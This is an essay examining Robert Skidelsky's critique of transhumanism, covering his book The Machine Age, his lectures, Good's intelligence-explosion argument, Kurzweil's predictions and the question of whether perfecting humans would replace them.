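# Robert Skidelsky's critique of transhumanism and the pursuit of machine perfection

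## Skidelsky, his book and the movement he criticised

Robert Skidelsky (1939–2026) was a British economic historian whose main work was a biography of the economist John Maynard Keynes. In his eighties he turned to the subject of machines, and he attacked transhumanism in a 2023 book and then in lectures, an interview and an essay. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Skidelsky argued that the movement was a religion under another name, and that its way of perfecting human beings would end up replacing them.

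Skidelsky came from a Russian household in Harbin, Manchuria. The Levy Economics Institute's *In Memoriam* (2026) recounts that he spent much of his childhood in Britain after a brief wartime internment in a Japanese camp. He taught at Warwick from 1978 to 2006. His three volumes on Keynes (1983, 1992 and 2000) won five prizes, and he wrote two of them while living in Keynes's house. He entered the House of Lords in 1991 and from 2001 sat as a crossbencher, without a party. He died on 15 April 2026, aged 86. The University of Warwick's *Reflections on the life and work of Emeritus Professor Lord Skidelsky* (2026) lists his book on machines as his last but focuses on Keynes.

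### A book in three stories

*The Machine Age* (Skidelsky, 2023) began as an attempt to update a short essay by Keynes, "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" (1930), in which Keynes predicted that people alive about now would need to work only three hours a day. Skidelsky found that average real income per head in rich countries had risen about fivefold since 1930, much as Keynes expected, but that the full-time working week had shrunk only from about 50 hours to 40. He attributed the shortfall to wants that grow with incomes, the meaning people find in work, and the capture of the gains by a few. The prospect of more leisure also carried the threat that people would become useless.

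He told two more similar stories, each with what he called a vision of heaven and hell. In the one about freedom, technology that made information cheap weakened religious and political authority, but it also lets companies and governments watch everybody. He compared this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen governor can observe every inmate. He thought people now accept this surveillance willingly because it is convenient.

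The other story is about survival. Its threats are nuclear war, global warming and engineered pandemics, and its promise changed as Skidelsky retold it. In the preface to the book, the promise is freedom from natural disaster. It became longer life in *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI* (Skidelsky, 2024), and freedom from disease and even immortality in his *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair* (2024). Transhumanists hope for the same things, so the later versions bring the story much closer to the movement he was criticising.

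The stories share an idea that Skidelsky took from the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who announced an "age of machinery" in 1829. Carlyle saw new industrial techniques, the division of labour and impersonal bureaucracy coming together in that age, and he put a "mechanical philosophy" ahead of them all. On this view the world is a machine, or a clock that God wound up, and people are machines for producing value. Human behaviour must then obey laws like those of physics, and anyone who learns them can use them to build a better society. In his summary of *The Machine Age* (2023), Skidelsky wrote, "What started as a metaphor became, in the eighteenth century, a project." As a modern example, he quoted a Google training manager who had asked how people can optimise their lives as they optimise their technology. Skidelsky replied that the question "confuses process with purpose". What is optimal for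 a criminal is not optimal for society, and optimising cannot determine which of the two to aim at.

Skidelsky went as far as defining technology as the application of the mechanical philosophy, first to work and then to life in general. This lets him treat machines as the product of an idea that people could in principle give up, while many others see an unstoppable process. It also biases his argument against technology, because a vaccine then counts as a step towards treating people as mechanisms before anyone has looked at what it did for them. Andrei Rogobete made a related complaint in *‘The Machine Age’ by Robert Skidelsky*, a mostly admiring review for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics. He wrote that the book is more a history of ideas about machines than a history of technology, and that it underplays the good that technology did for working conditions. A reviewer in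 The Spectator Australia found the book "eccentric and even cranky", if sometimes enjoyably so.

### Where artificial intelligence enters

Skidelsky turns to AI late in the book, in a part headed "Towards Apocalypse", after seven chapters on work and six on "The Quest for Perfection". The order matters to his argument. Enlightenment thinkers believed in perfectibility, the improvement of human nature and society without limit, and they rejected Augustine's doctrine of original sin, which holds that no human effort can cure the flaw in human nature. Skidelsky read the making of AI as "a deliberate attempt to rescue the quest for perfectibility" from the damage that human intelligence had done to it in the twentieth century, through two world wars and Soviet communism. On this reading, people who were too irrational to perfect themselves would build a more rational intelligence to do it.

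Skidelsky's main example is John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to create game theory and the electronic computer. In *A Tale of Frankenstein* (2024), Skidelsky wrote that von Neumann belonged to a circle that saw mathematics as the only answer to the madness of the wars, and that he hoped to base human affairs on axioms as firm as those of geometry. In 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel ended the mathematical part of that hope with his incompleteness theorem, and von Neumann went on to work on weapons and computing. His computer MANIAC was first used for thermonuclear bomb calculations. Skidelsky also discussed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, usually considered the birthplace of AI as a field, and called its founding proposition "pure Neumann".

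"Deliberate" is a strong word for this evidence. The Dartmouth proposition was that a machine can simulate any feature of intelligence that someone can describe precisely enough. It contains nothing about improving humanity, and von Neumann was not among the four men who wrote the proposal. Skidelsky himself later gave another origin, in wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park and American defence research during the Cold War. Both accounts can be true, and perhaps are in von Neumann's case, but inferring a military motive takes far less interpretation than inferring a redemptive one.

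### The texts

Skidelsky treated the subject in five main places.

- *The Machine Age*, which Allen Lane published on 2 November 2023. Skidelsky remarked that it had come out in three countries under three titles. The German title (April 2024) asks outright whether we are being replaced. The American edition, Other Press' *Mindless* (2024), followed that autumn.
- A lecture of 13 June 2024 at the Brompton Oratory, a Catholic church in London. In the edited text, Skidelsky (2024), in *Will Artificial Intelligence replace us?*, called transhumanism a "pseudo-religious movement" and named the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord.
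- The Frankenstein lecture at Bard College, New York, on 19 November 2024. A Levy Institute working paper carries the text as well, under the name *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (Skidelsky, 2024). Here he added a third philosopher, William MacAskill, and called the three men transhumanism's "leading lights".
- An interview with Lynn Parramore, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Can We Avoid a Franken-Future with AI?*, from shortly before the American election of November 2024. In it he said that humanness consists of imperfection.
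- An essay of 2025. Skidelsky (2025), in *Humans and Machines*, drew together several talks, and a reader posted the text with his permission on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruists, on 12 July. Skidelsky names neither transhumanism nor longtermism there. He writes about jobs, health, social cohesion and above all weapons, and calls himself a neo-Luddite, meaning that further innovation now adds too little to justify its dangers.

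### Transhumanism and its neighbours

At Bard, Skidelsky described longtermism as transhumanism's creed and effective altruism as its method. The three movements share people and donors, but they are separate, and a person can hold to any one of them without the others.

The biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism. *Silicon Valley’s Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, traces the word to 1927, though Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" dates from 1957. Lecture slides from the Bath Royal Literary and Scientific Institution (BRLSI, 2023) quote a common definition, by which the movement affirms both "the possibility and desirability" of fundamental change in the human condition. The movement therefore makes both a factual claim and a moral one.

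The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Singularitarians expect it and want to steer it, but one can also expect it with dread. Skidelsky used two definitions of the Singularity, and a machine might meet one without meeting the other. At the Oratory, he defined it as the moment when machines become self-aware. Later, at Bard, he defined it as the moment when they surpass humans in everything humans do.

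Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Ord and MacAskill helped to start it in Oxford in 2009 with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, developed largely within effective altruism. Many effective altruists do not share this view, and a member who donates to buy malaria nets need not have any opinion about the distant future.

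Of the three philosophers, Bostrom fits Skidelsky's composite best. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, wrote the best-known book on superintelligence, and developed the concept of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. But even he doesn't fit it perfectly. A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom also co-founded, found his treatment of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he looks for the worst outcome before he looks for the opportunities.

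Skidelsky also got some details about the institutions wrong. He told his Bard audience that Bostrom headed the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford had closed seven months earlier, and that MacAskill headed the Global Priorities Institute, whose founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. These errors matter little to his critique. His conflation of transhumanism with longtermism is a more serious problem, because an objection to counting the happiness of unborn billions does not apply to a transhumanist who wants to cure ageing in people now alive, and an objection to turning people into machines does not apply to a longtermist who is worried about the next pandemic.

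### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, made the argument that connects the Singularity to superintelligence. He published it in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
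3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Its successor could do the same, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a condition to the conclusion: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

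The argument requires machines to be skilled at design, but not conscious. Its weak point is the step from one improvement to an endless series of them. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability doubles about every seven generations without limit. But suppose improvements get harder to find, so that the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on. The improvements still never end, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good's premises do not establish which of these patterns real machines would follow. The length of each generation also matters, because growth spread over several centuries would hardly be an explosion.

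Skidelsky used the argument in both lectures. He began from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, and added that machine design is one of those domains. At the Oratory he said that modestly superintelligent machines "could" design better ones, and in November he changed this to "will". Both times he quoted the line about the last invention without naming Good and without the condition about control that Good had put in the same sentence. The omission is unfortunate because Skidelsky thought the transhumanist programme failed on control, since nobody can guarantee that the new god will be benevolent.

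### Kurzweil's dates

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil instead predicts the Singularity by extrapolating trends. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" rather than the hundred one would intuitively expect. The figure assumes that the pace of progress doubles every decade. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 times the pace of the year 2000 add up to 20,460 years' worth of progress. Nearly all of this total depends on the last few doublings. If the pace levelled off in 2050, the century would yield about 2,200 years' worth, still a great deal but only a ninth of the total.

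In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by written conversation. He set the Singularity at 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. He expects microscopic robots in the bloodstream to link the human brain to computers outside the body during the 2030s, and this merger to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. A reviewer of the second book, in a piece also titled *The Singularity is Nearer*, highlighted Kurzweil's remark that the first superhuman AI was probably closer in time to the reader than his previous book, published in 2012.

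Lengthening life is part of the same programme. Kurzweil wrote a health manual, *Transcend* (2009), with the physician Terry Grossman. The New York Review of Books noted that it aimed to help readers live long enough for later technology to make them immortal. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of the newer Singularity book, the science writer Sam Kean accepted that many of the predictions could come true someday, but the insistence that it would all happen so soon spoiled the book for him.

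In Good's account, machines leave people behind, while in Kurzweil's, people keep up by becoming partly machine. A Kurzweilian can therefore answer the charge that transhumanism replaces the humans it sets out to perfect by saying that those who merge with machines are still there afterwards. Skidelsky did not take up that answer in his lectures at the Oratory and Bard, where he argued against Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill and did not mention Kurzweil. He came nearest to it in Miami, where he said that people approach perfect health and immortal life as they become more "robotic or computer like", and that it was "surely open to question" in what sense they would remain human.

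## Transhumanism as a substitute religion

Skidelsky thought transhumanists had adopted the Christian story of salvation but left out sin. He never traced the full intellectual origins of transhumanism in one place, but readers can piece them together from the book and the two 2024 lectures.

### From Eden to the machine

Skidelsky's account begins in Genesis. Human beings were perfect in the Garden of Eden, fell when they gave in to the Serpent, and can hope for redemption and a return. At the Oratory, Skidelsky traced the striving for perfection to the belief that God made people in his own image. Christianity also restrained that striving. The middle part of *The Machine Age* follows the dream of an ideal society from Plato's republic onwards and contrasts it with Augustine's view that rulers share in original sin like everybody else, so the perfect city has to wait for God.

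Enlightenment thinkers had no lost Eden to return to, so paradise now lay entirely in the future, and people would have to build it themselves. In Skidelsky's view, this changed how rulers governed. Earlier rulers assumed that nobody could correct human behaviour, while the new ones aimed to perfect it, and he considered Soviet communism the chief example. At Bard, he explained communism's appeal by the collapse of the old religion. "Lost faith left a gaping hole", he said, and communism filled it with a creed whose adherents saw it as mathematics applied to society. Technology took over the same role. H. G. Wells had written that men must become like gods or perish, and Skidelsky thought that some scientists and philosophers now looked to a superintelligent machine as the new God.

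Skidelsky's own prologue complicates the idea that transhumanism descends from Christianity. In it he listed what ancient peoples asked of their gods (victory, health, sex and abundance) and retold a Chinese tale from the fifth century BCE about a singing automaton that flirted with the king's concubines. He saw such stories as evidence of a "perennial human urge to transcend the human". An urge that old and widespread doesn't need a Christian source. Prometheus is also less peculiarly western than he told his Bard audience, since Polynesians tell how Māui got fire from its keeper. The plot may be distinctively Christian, with a single history that runs through a crisis to a final deliverance. The Singularity fits that plot quite well, but a drug that slows ageing doesn't.

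### Keynes's paradise

Skidelsky used Keynes's 1930 essay as his worked example, and it is the easiest place to check Skidelsky's argument. Keynes wrote for readers who knew their Bible. He thought his three-hour day would satisfy "the old Adam in most of us", and he offered the lilies of the field, which neither toil nor spin, as a model for the age of leisure.

In Skidelsky's reading of Keynes, capitalism is the Devil and the machine leads people towards God. Keynes regarded the love of money as a neurosis that later generations would hand over to specialists in mental disease. But it also builds up the capital that ends scarcity, so the Devil returns humanity to its Creator. Skidelsky's posthumous article *Keynes for Our Times* (2026) calls this a *felix culpa*, or "fortunate fault", the Christian phrase for Adam's sin, which made redemption possible. Keynes also wrote that avarice, usury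 and precaution "must be our gods for a little longer still", which supports this reading even better than the passages Skidelsky quoted.

Keynes's forecast left out original sin. He assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. Skidelsky pointed out that violence and lust come near the top of the Christian list of sins, and that Keynes treated them as accidents which better education and management would prevent. He therefore called Keynes a Pelagian, after Augustine's opponent Pelagius, who held that people can become good by their own effort. Keynes even used the "old Adam", a traditional name for sinful human nature, to mean only a habit of work.

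This is convincing about the imagery but a little unfair to the forecast. Near the end of the essay, Keynes returned to population and war and put them first among the things that would decide how fast humanity reached "economic bliss". He named these conditions and did not deny that they might fail. Still, he described them as matters of power and determination, which is roughly what a Pelagian would say. He also grew gloomier. By the late 1930s he thought civilisation "a thin and precarious crust", and he told Virginia Woolf that he would be inclined not to destroy Christianity if morality proved impossible without it.

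### Three Frankensteins

At Bard, Skidelsky told the modern part of the story through three makers who set out to create gods and created monsters.

In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein wants to banish disease and imagines a new species that will bless him as its creator. Skidelsky found in him a mixture of real benevolence and hunger for glory that he then saw in all the others. He quoted the dying Victor's advice to avoid ambition, even in science, but in the novel Victor immediately takes it back. "Yet why do I say this?" he asks, and adds that another may succeed where he failed. Skidelsky also mentioned but did not pursue the theory that the creature turns to murder because Victor loathes it, which is much the same explanation the creature gives. If the creature is right, Victor's fault was abandoning it, and the novel is a weaker argument against making such things at all.

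Skidelsky's second Frankenstein is John von Neumann. He was fascinated by a man who believed in mathematics as "the path to salvation" and accepted evil as a means to good. Much of the portrait depends on quotations, several of them from Benjamín Labatut's *The MANIAC* (2023). Skidelsky introduced it as a book about von Neumann, but it is a novel, and Labatut wrote much of it as monologues for people who had known von Neumann.

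| What von Neumann supposedly said | Source Skidelsky gave | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| It would be unethical for scientists to hold back from what is feasible, however terrible the consequences | Labatut | His wife Klára's recollection of a night in 1945, which George Dyson printed in *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) |
| "For progress there is no cure" | None | Von Neumann's own article "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955) |
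| If someone tells him precisely what a machine cannot do, he can make a machine that does it | None | The physicist E. T. Jaynes's memory of a talk in 1948 |
| "All processes that are unstable we shall control" | A paper for the Atomic Energy Commission | Probably the physicist Freeman Dyson's own description, from 1988, of von Neumann's hopes for controlling the weather |
| Cavemen created the gods, and we might do the same | One of his last letters | Probably Labatut |
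| People may one day begin to merge with machines | None | Probably Labatut |

The most damaging remark, about ethics, therefore still stands. *The techno-optimist fallacy* (O'Connell, 2023), a review of the book, shows that Skidelsky had already quoted it there in slightly different words, before he knew the novel. But the two remarks most important to a religious reading, about making gods and merging with machines, are the least well supported. A sentence that Skidelsky credited to the physicist Richard Feynman, about one man's "monomania" giving us the high-tech world, is also almost certainly Labatut's, since Feynman is one of the novel's narrators.

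Von Neumann's link to the Singularity is real but looser than Skidelsky claimed. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam reported nothing about machines surpassing people. Skidelsky read that later meaning into the word and credited von Neumann with having foreseen it.

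Skidelsky also overstated Gödel's result when he told his audience that no formal system can be both complete and consistent. Gödel's first theorem applies to consistent systems that contain ordinary arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. For any such system, there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. His second theorem, which von Neumann worked out independently after hearing of the first, adds that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, although a different system may be able to. Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof of that kind for arithmetic in 1936. Some weaker theories are both consistent and complete. One is elementary geometry, which was von Neumann's model for society in Skidelsky's account, and for which Alfred Tarski found a complete set of axioms.

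Gödel's theorems are about proofs in arithmetic. A legal code can leave some cases undecided and still govern a country. The idea that Gödel's work turned a disappointed von Neumann into "a mind for hire" also comes from Labatut. Von Neumann actually kept publishing important pure mathematics throughout the 1930s.

Skidelsky compared the billionaires, scientists and philosophers who want superintelligent beings "to save humanity from itself" to Victor Frankenstein, and called their work the God Project. Unlike Victor, they worry beforehand that their god may turn out malignant, and some have asked for a pause, but only to make the project safe. The comparison fits the companies that build the machines better than it fits the philosophers, who have created nothing that could turn on anyone.

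### Ancestry, resemblance and truth

Skidelsky conflated the claims that transhumanism descends from religion, that it works like a religion, and that it is therefore false or dangerous. One can accept either of the first two and still reject the conclusion.

Bostrom accepts much of this ancestry. His history opens with Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who finds a herb of immortality and loses it to a snake. It continues through Prometheus and the alchemists to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wondered in the eighteenth century whether medicine could lengthen life without fixed limit. But Bostrom traces transhumanism itself to "rational humanism", which relies on science and criticism rather than revelation. He therefore sees the Enlightenment as a break with the Christian story that Skidelsky thought it continued. He mentions a theological version of the Singularity, which goes back to the Jesuit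 palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, but says it never caught on among transhumanists.

Critics can find other origins for transhumanism. The theologian Dürr, in *Transhumanism*, traces it to eugenics, and Julian Huxley, who named the movement, did preside over Britain's Eugenics Society. Because there are so many possible origins, the one a critic chooses may reflect the critic more than the movement.

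The historian David Edgerton, in *Human Says No*, objected that *The Machine Age* is "not a book about machines, but about books", a conversation with great authors from Plato to Keynes, most of whom were not writing about machines. This objection weakens the religious genealogy in particular. A plot that recurs in Genesis, Condorcet and Kurzweil may have passed from one to the next, or people who fear death may have invented it several times, and telling which requires looking at the believers. O'Gieblyn (2017), in *God in the Machine*, recalls first reading Kurzweil in 2006, a few years after she left Bible school and stopped believing in God, which is the order of events that Skidelsky's "gaping hole" predicts. Mormon and Christian transhumanists are a problem for Skidelsky because they still believe in God, so transhumanism can hardly be a substitute for that belief. According to IEET's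 *Transhumanism*, they see the movement as "an apotheosis of religion itself".

The resemblance is easier to defend, and others noticed it well before Skidelsky. The Dublin Review of Books' *Thinking Machines* (2017) compared transhumanists to the millenarians who have always expected to see the dead raised. An academic study, *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, objects that the transhumanist Max More underplays the members' faith that enhancement will turn out well when he defines the movement as a study of promises and dangers. Bostrom gave the question its own section in his *Transhumanist FAQ*, where he granted that the movement may do some of what religion does, such as giving people a sense of purpose, but through technology and without the supernatural.

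In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded to the writer George Gilder, who had called his outlook a substitute vision for people who have lost their faith, a charge very close to Skidelsky's thesis. Kurzweil admitted the similarity but said that he had not been looking for a faith. He said he had begun to study technological trends because an inventor needs to know when the world will be ready for an invention. This is a fair reply about his motives, but it does less to remove the resemblance to religion, since in the same book he described evolution as moving towards God and the freeing of thought from biology as a spiritual undertaking.

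Some critics of transhumanism think that comparing it to religion is too generous. A writer in The New Atlantis argued that biblical religion is rooted in "binding discipline", whereas transhumanists offer wilful creativity. A commenter in the online debate *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)* suggested it was more useful to ask whether organisations that think about the Singularity run a serious risk of behaving like religious ones. The commenter answered "Not especially", but thought the idea would attract some people who might otherwise have been drawn to religion.

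Even if Skidelsky is right about both the ancestry and the resemblance, it doesn't follow that machines cannot surpass people or that nobody will live to 200. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but observations later supported it.

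The origin of a belief matters in a more limited way. If a belief grew out of a wish, the believer's confidence is not evidence for it, and other people should examine the arguments. Kurzweil was born in 1948, and the dates he predicts fall just early enough for him to hope to benefit, so it seems reasonable to be suspicious of them. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is different, because anyone who rejects it has to find the faulty step.

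Skidelsky did have a better argument, and transhumanism's religious genealogy helps to identify it. In the Christian story, flawed people cannot save themselves. Technologists, he told the Institute for New Economic Thinking, believe that advanced science can eliminate humanity's errors: "You abolish original sin." The argument can also be stated without the theology.

1. The people who would build a superintelligent machine are flawed, and they disagree about morals.
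2. The machine can get its moral rules only from people.
3. So nobody can guarantee that it will be good.

This argument does not depend on Plato or Augustine for its strength. It does not show that the machine will be bad, and Bostrom has long worried about the same thing.

The charge that transhumanism is dangerous relies more on the comparison with communism. Bostrom answers that the Nazis and Stalin discredited attempts to improve the world "through a centrally imposed vision", and that transhumanists emphasise individual liberty. This answer works for a person who chooses to take a drug or have an implant. But Skidelsky's comparison still largely holds for superintelligence, because a few companies would build it and everybody else would have to live with it.

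### Skidelsky's religious remedy

Skidelsky closed the Oratory lecture by saying that the only sane response was a religious one, in which people "must stop playing at God" and ask what God wants of them. He urged believers not to keep their religion private, and to look for a language they could share with secular people who worry about human survival. In *Robert Skidelsky on Keynes, AI, the future of work, and more*, an interview with Project Syndicate, he described religion and science as complements and wanted religious leaders at the front of the debate about AI. As a practical step, he proposed stopping all investment in AI development, except for specially sanctioned purposes such as relieving suffering.

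In the preface to his book, Skidelsky found it "inconceivable" that religious thinking would recover widely enough to change events in time, and concluded that a plague of locusts would have to come first. He had in mind the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of a crisis deep enough to change minds but not so deep that it wipes people out, and he insisted that nobody could or should arrange one. Luka Murphy, reviewing for the Catholic Herald, enjoyed Skidelsky's attack on "AI messianism" but found no final remedy in the book.

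Steven Poole made a sharper objection in The Spectator's *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023). He wrote that Skidelsky does not take seriously the AI builders' own arguments that their work might kill everyone, and only points out that they are hungry for Armageddon. Poole added that Skidelsky's own solution is also religious in some sense, "a kind of sociable monasticism". But Skidelsky objected to people worshipping something they have made themselves, which Christians call idolatry, not to religion as such. He can therefore recommend a religious solution without contradicting himself.

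Skidelsky then needs a way to tell religion from a substitute for it, and he didn't give one. In the lectures and the interview he offered no argument that God exists. He argued that people need religion, both to give life a purpose and to restrain science, but transhumanists can say something similar for their own creed. If religion is justified by meeting the needs that the loss of faith left unmet, one can object to a substitute only for meeting them badly. Skidelsky also argued that transhumanists cannot bind a superintelligence to an agreed morality because no such agreement exists, but people disagree at least as much about what God wants. When he lamented that we can no longer imagine a God who cares for us, Poole replied that plenty of people can, and "the problem is that He cares for no one else".

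Skidelsky's last texts depend less on God. In his 2025 essay, he retold Keynes's return to Eden but ended with the neo-Luddite advice to enjoy what technology has already given us. In his posthumous article on Keynes, he asked whether politicians need an apocalypse to jolt them or whether "a better analysis of our problems" might be enough, a hope that an atheist could share.

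## Whether perfecting humans means replacing them

Skidelsky makes his main argument against transhumanism in a few lines near the end of *The Machine Age*. It does not depend on God and can be set out in four steps.

1. Fallibility is a necessary feature of human nature.
2. Culture and morality grow out of it, because people turn their imperfections into "interior aesthetic and moral values".
3. Perfecting people would remove their imperfections.
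4. A perfected human would therefore no longer be human, and would have no culture.

Skidelsky wrote that straightening humanity's "crooked timber" would lead to "the extinction of humanness as we know it", and he called a culture of robots a contradiction in terms. A year later, he told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that people who aim to eliminate imperfection will destroy humanity or, if they succeed, produce zombies. He agreed with the interviewer's shorter version of this view, saying, "Yes, a perfect being is inhuman."

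The image of crooked timber comes from an essay Immanuel Kant published in 1784. Kant was explaining why no society will find a perfectly just ruler when he wrote that nobody can make anything entirely straight from the wood people are made of. He immediately added that nature requires us only to approach that ideal. Kant therefore thought people should work towards perfection even though they could never reach it, whereas Skidelsky thought reaching it would be a catastrophe.

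The claim that fallibility is "necessary" is ambiguous. It could mean that everyone who has ever lived has made mistakes, but a trait that all humans have shared so far need not be essential to being human. Until 1961 no one had been to space, and Yuri Gagarin was still human when he went there. The claim could instead mean that fallibility is part of the definition of "human", as three sides are part of the definition of a triangle. An infallible being would then not be human, but this is only a point about how to use the word, and transhumanists can accept it. Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, writes that people can become "something no longer accurately described as human", and he thinks human nature has no claim on our allegiance.

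So the premise about culture has to show that something valuable would be lost, and it has some force. Two people who never make a mistake at noughts and crosses draw every game, which is why adults give it up, and forgiveness would have no use among people who never wronged one another. But a practice can grow out of an imperfection and survive without it. Medicine exists because people fall ill, but people don't preserve illnesses for the sake of medicine, and audiences who have never seen tuberculosis still weep at *La traviata*.

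At Bard, Skidelsky gave the argument an older, theological form. He said that humanity is "constituted by its imperfection" and that evil is a necessary part of the "great chain of being", the traditional hierarchy of creatures below God. Removing everything low and evil, he argued, would spoil the harmony of the whole. This is a well-known explanation of why God permits evil. As advice to human beings, it proves too much, because it would have counted equally against eradicating smallpox or abolishing slavery.

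### Error, disease, death and wickedness

Skidelsky used "imperfection" to mean at least four things. Fallibility means error, the crooked timber suggests wickedness, and in Miami he was talking about disease and mortality. His argument works best for error and wickedness, since people who could not go wrong would have little use for much of art and morality. But transhumanists mostly write about disease and death. Max More expects posthumans to escape illness, ageing and inevitable death, although he also expects them to have "more refined emotions", with less anger if they prefer it.

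A vaccine prevents a disease and changes almost nothing else about a person. In Metanexus' *H+: True Transhumanism*, More uses vaccines as an example of an outside technology that becomes part of us. Vaccinated people still make mistakes, behave badly and die, so the argument from imperfection gives no reason to object to vaccines.

Skidelsky nevertheless refused to exempt medicine as a whole. He asked his Bard audience whether one could limit scientific advances to those of indisputable benefit, such as medical ones, and answered that "there are no unmitigated benefits" and no way to avoid balancing good and bad arbitrarily. This admission weakens his case. Without a clear line between good and harmful advances, calling a technology inhuman settles nothing until somebody has weighed its effects. He said that the balance depends on one's view of what it is to be human, but that view is what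 he needed his argument to establish.

Deafness is a good example for Skidelsky, although he did not use it. Sign languages and the communities that use them grew out of what hearing people consider an imperfection. For that reason, some deaf people oppose giving infants cochlear implants, which bypass the damaged part of the inner ear and send electrical signals straight to the auditory nerve. If every deaf child received an implant, a culture might well disappear, but the children would be no less human for being able to hear.

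Greatly extended life would not abolish death either. Even if medicine stopped ageing completely and everyone kept a healthy young adult's risk of dying, say one in 2,000 each year, half would die within about 1,400 years from accidents, violence and infections. A culture that needs death would still have it, though perhaps with less urgency. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become unbearable once people ran out of the desires that gave them a reason to continue. Skidelsky could have made a stronger case with this argument than with his remark in Miami about people becoming robotic, because Williams identified what people would lose.

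Skidelsky's argument is strongest against a drug that removes cruelty. In his book, he quotes Aldous Huxley's prediction of a drug that would make people love their servitude, and the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who asks how reformers know that human inclinations need reforming. A drug that made it impossible to hurt anyone would take away a moral choice, and people who had taken it could not resist a single tyrant who had not. But a milder drug might only remove the pleasure that some people take in other people's pain. Many people already feel no such pleasure, and nobody thinks them less human or their kindness worthless. The milder drug would make cruel people like them in this respect.

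An uploaded mind would be a copy of someone's brain running as a computer program. A faithful copy would have no body to fall ill, but it would keep the original's bad temper, poor memory and mistaken opinions. Since it could be so imperfect, perfection can't be the reason for denying that it is human. Skidelsky's reason was that a mind is more than a brain.

### Improvement without perfection

More's main reply is that transhumanists do not want to perfect anybody. "Transhumanism is about continual improvement, not perfection or paradise", he writes for Metanexus, because perfection would be a state in which nothing changes. He coined the word "extropia" for a goal that recedes as people approach it. He allows for a few exceptions, such as Singularitarians who expect superintelligence to transform the world almost instantly, and the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to eliminate all suffering.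 More also favours a theory of knowledge in which no belief is beyond criticism, and people who accept it must expect to keep making mistakes.

This reply defeats the argument as Skidelsky stated it, at least for transhumanists who share More's view. It also draws on a tension in Skidelsky's account. He traced people's striving to the image of God in them, but he also said that humanness consists of imperfection. These claims are compatible if humans are creatures who strive for a perfection they lack, but then endless improvement would preserve what is human about them.

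Yet a long series of improvements can replace something without ever perfecting it. If each generation altered itself slightly, all parents might recognise their children as human, but the thousandth generation might still have almost nothing in common with the first. More accepts that outcome. Julian Huxley, however, defined transhumanism in 1957 as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", so a programme that ended with something other than human beings would have failed by his definition.

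Replacing a species is also different from replacing a person. A child changes enormously while growing up, but nobody says an adult has replaced the child. Humanity as a biological kind could disappear gradually while every individual lived through the changes and was glad of them. To object to this, Skidelsky would have had to say who had been harmed.

Bostrom (2005) argues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that the result need not be worse. He was answering the bioethicist Leon Kass, who had called for respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature". Bostrom replied that nature also gives us cancer and dementia, and that human nature is a source of murder, torture and genocide. He distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence or worthiness, and argues that a posthuman could have both. He adds that we might already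 look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, since we live in cities, talk over long distances and have a life expectancy three times as long, and that none of this has debased us.

The hunter-gatherer comparison is weaker than it looks. Much of the gain in life expectancy comes from fewer children dying, and most of the other changes are to our surroundings. These changes show that people with much the same brains can live very differently, but we can infer little from them about what would happen if our brains changed. When Bostrom later wrote more about dignity as a quality, a critic in The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objected that he drew on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but passed over Kolnai's warnings against a posthuman world.

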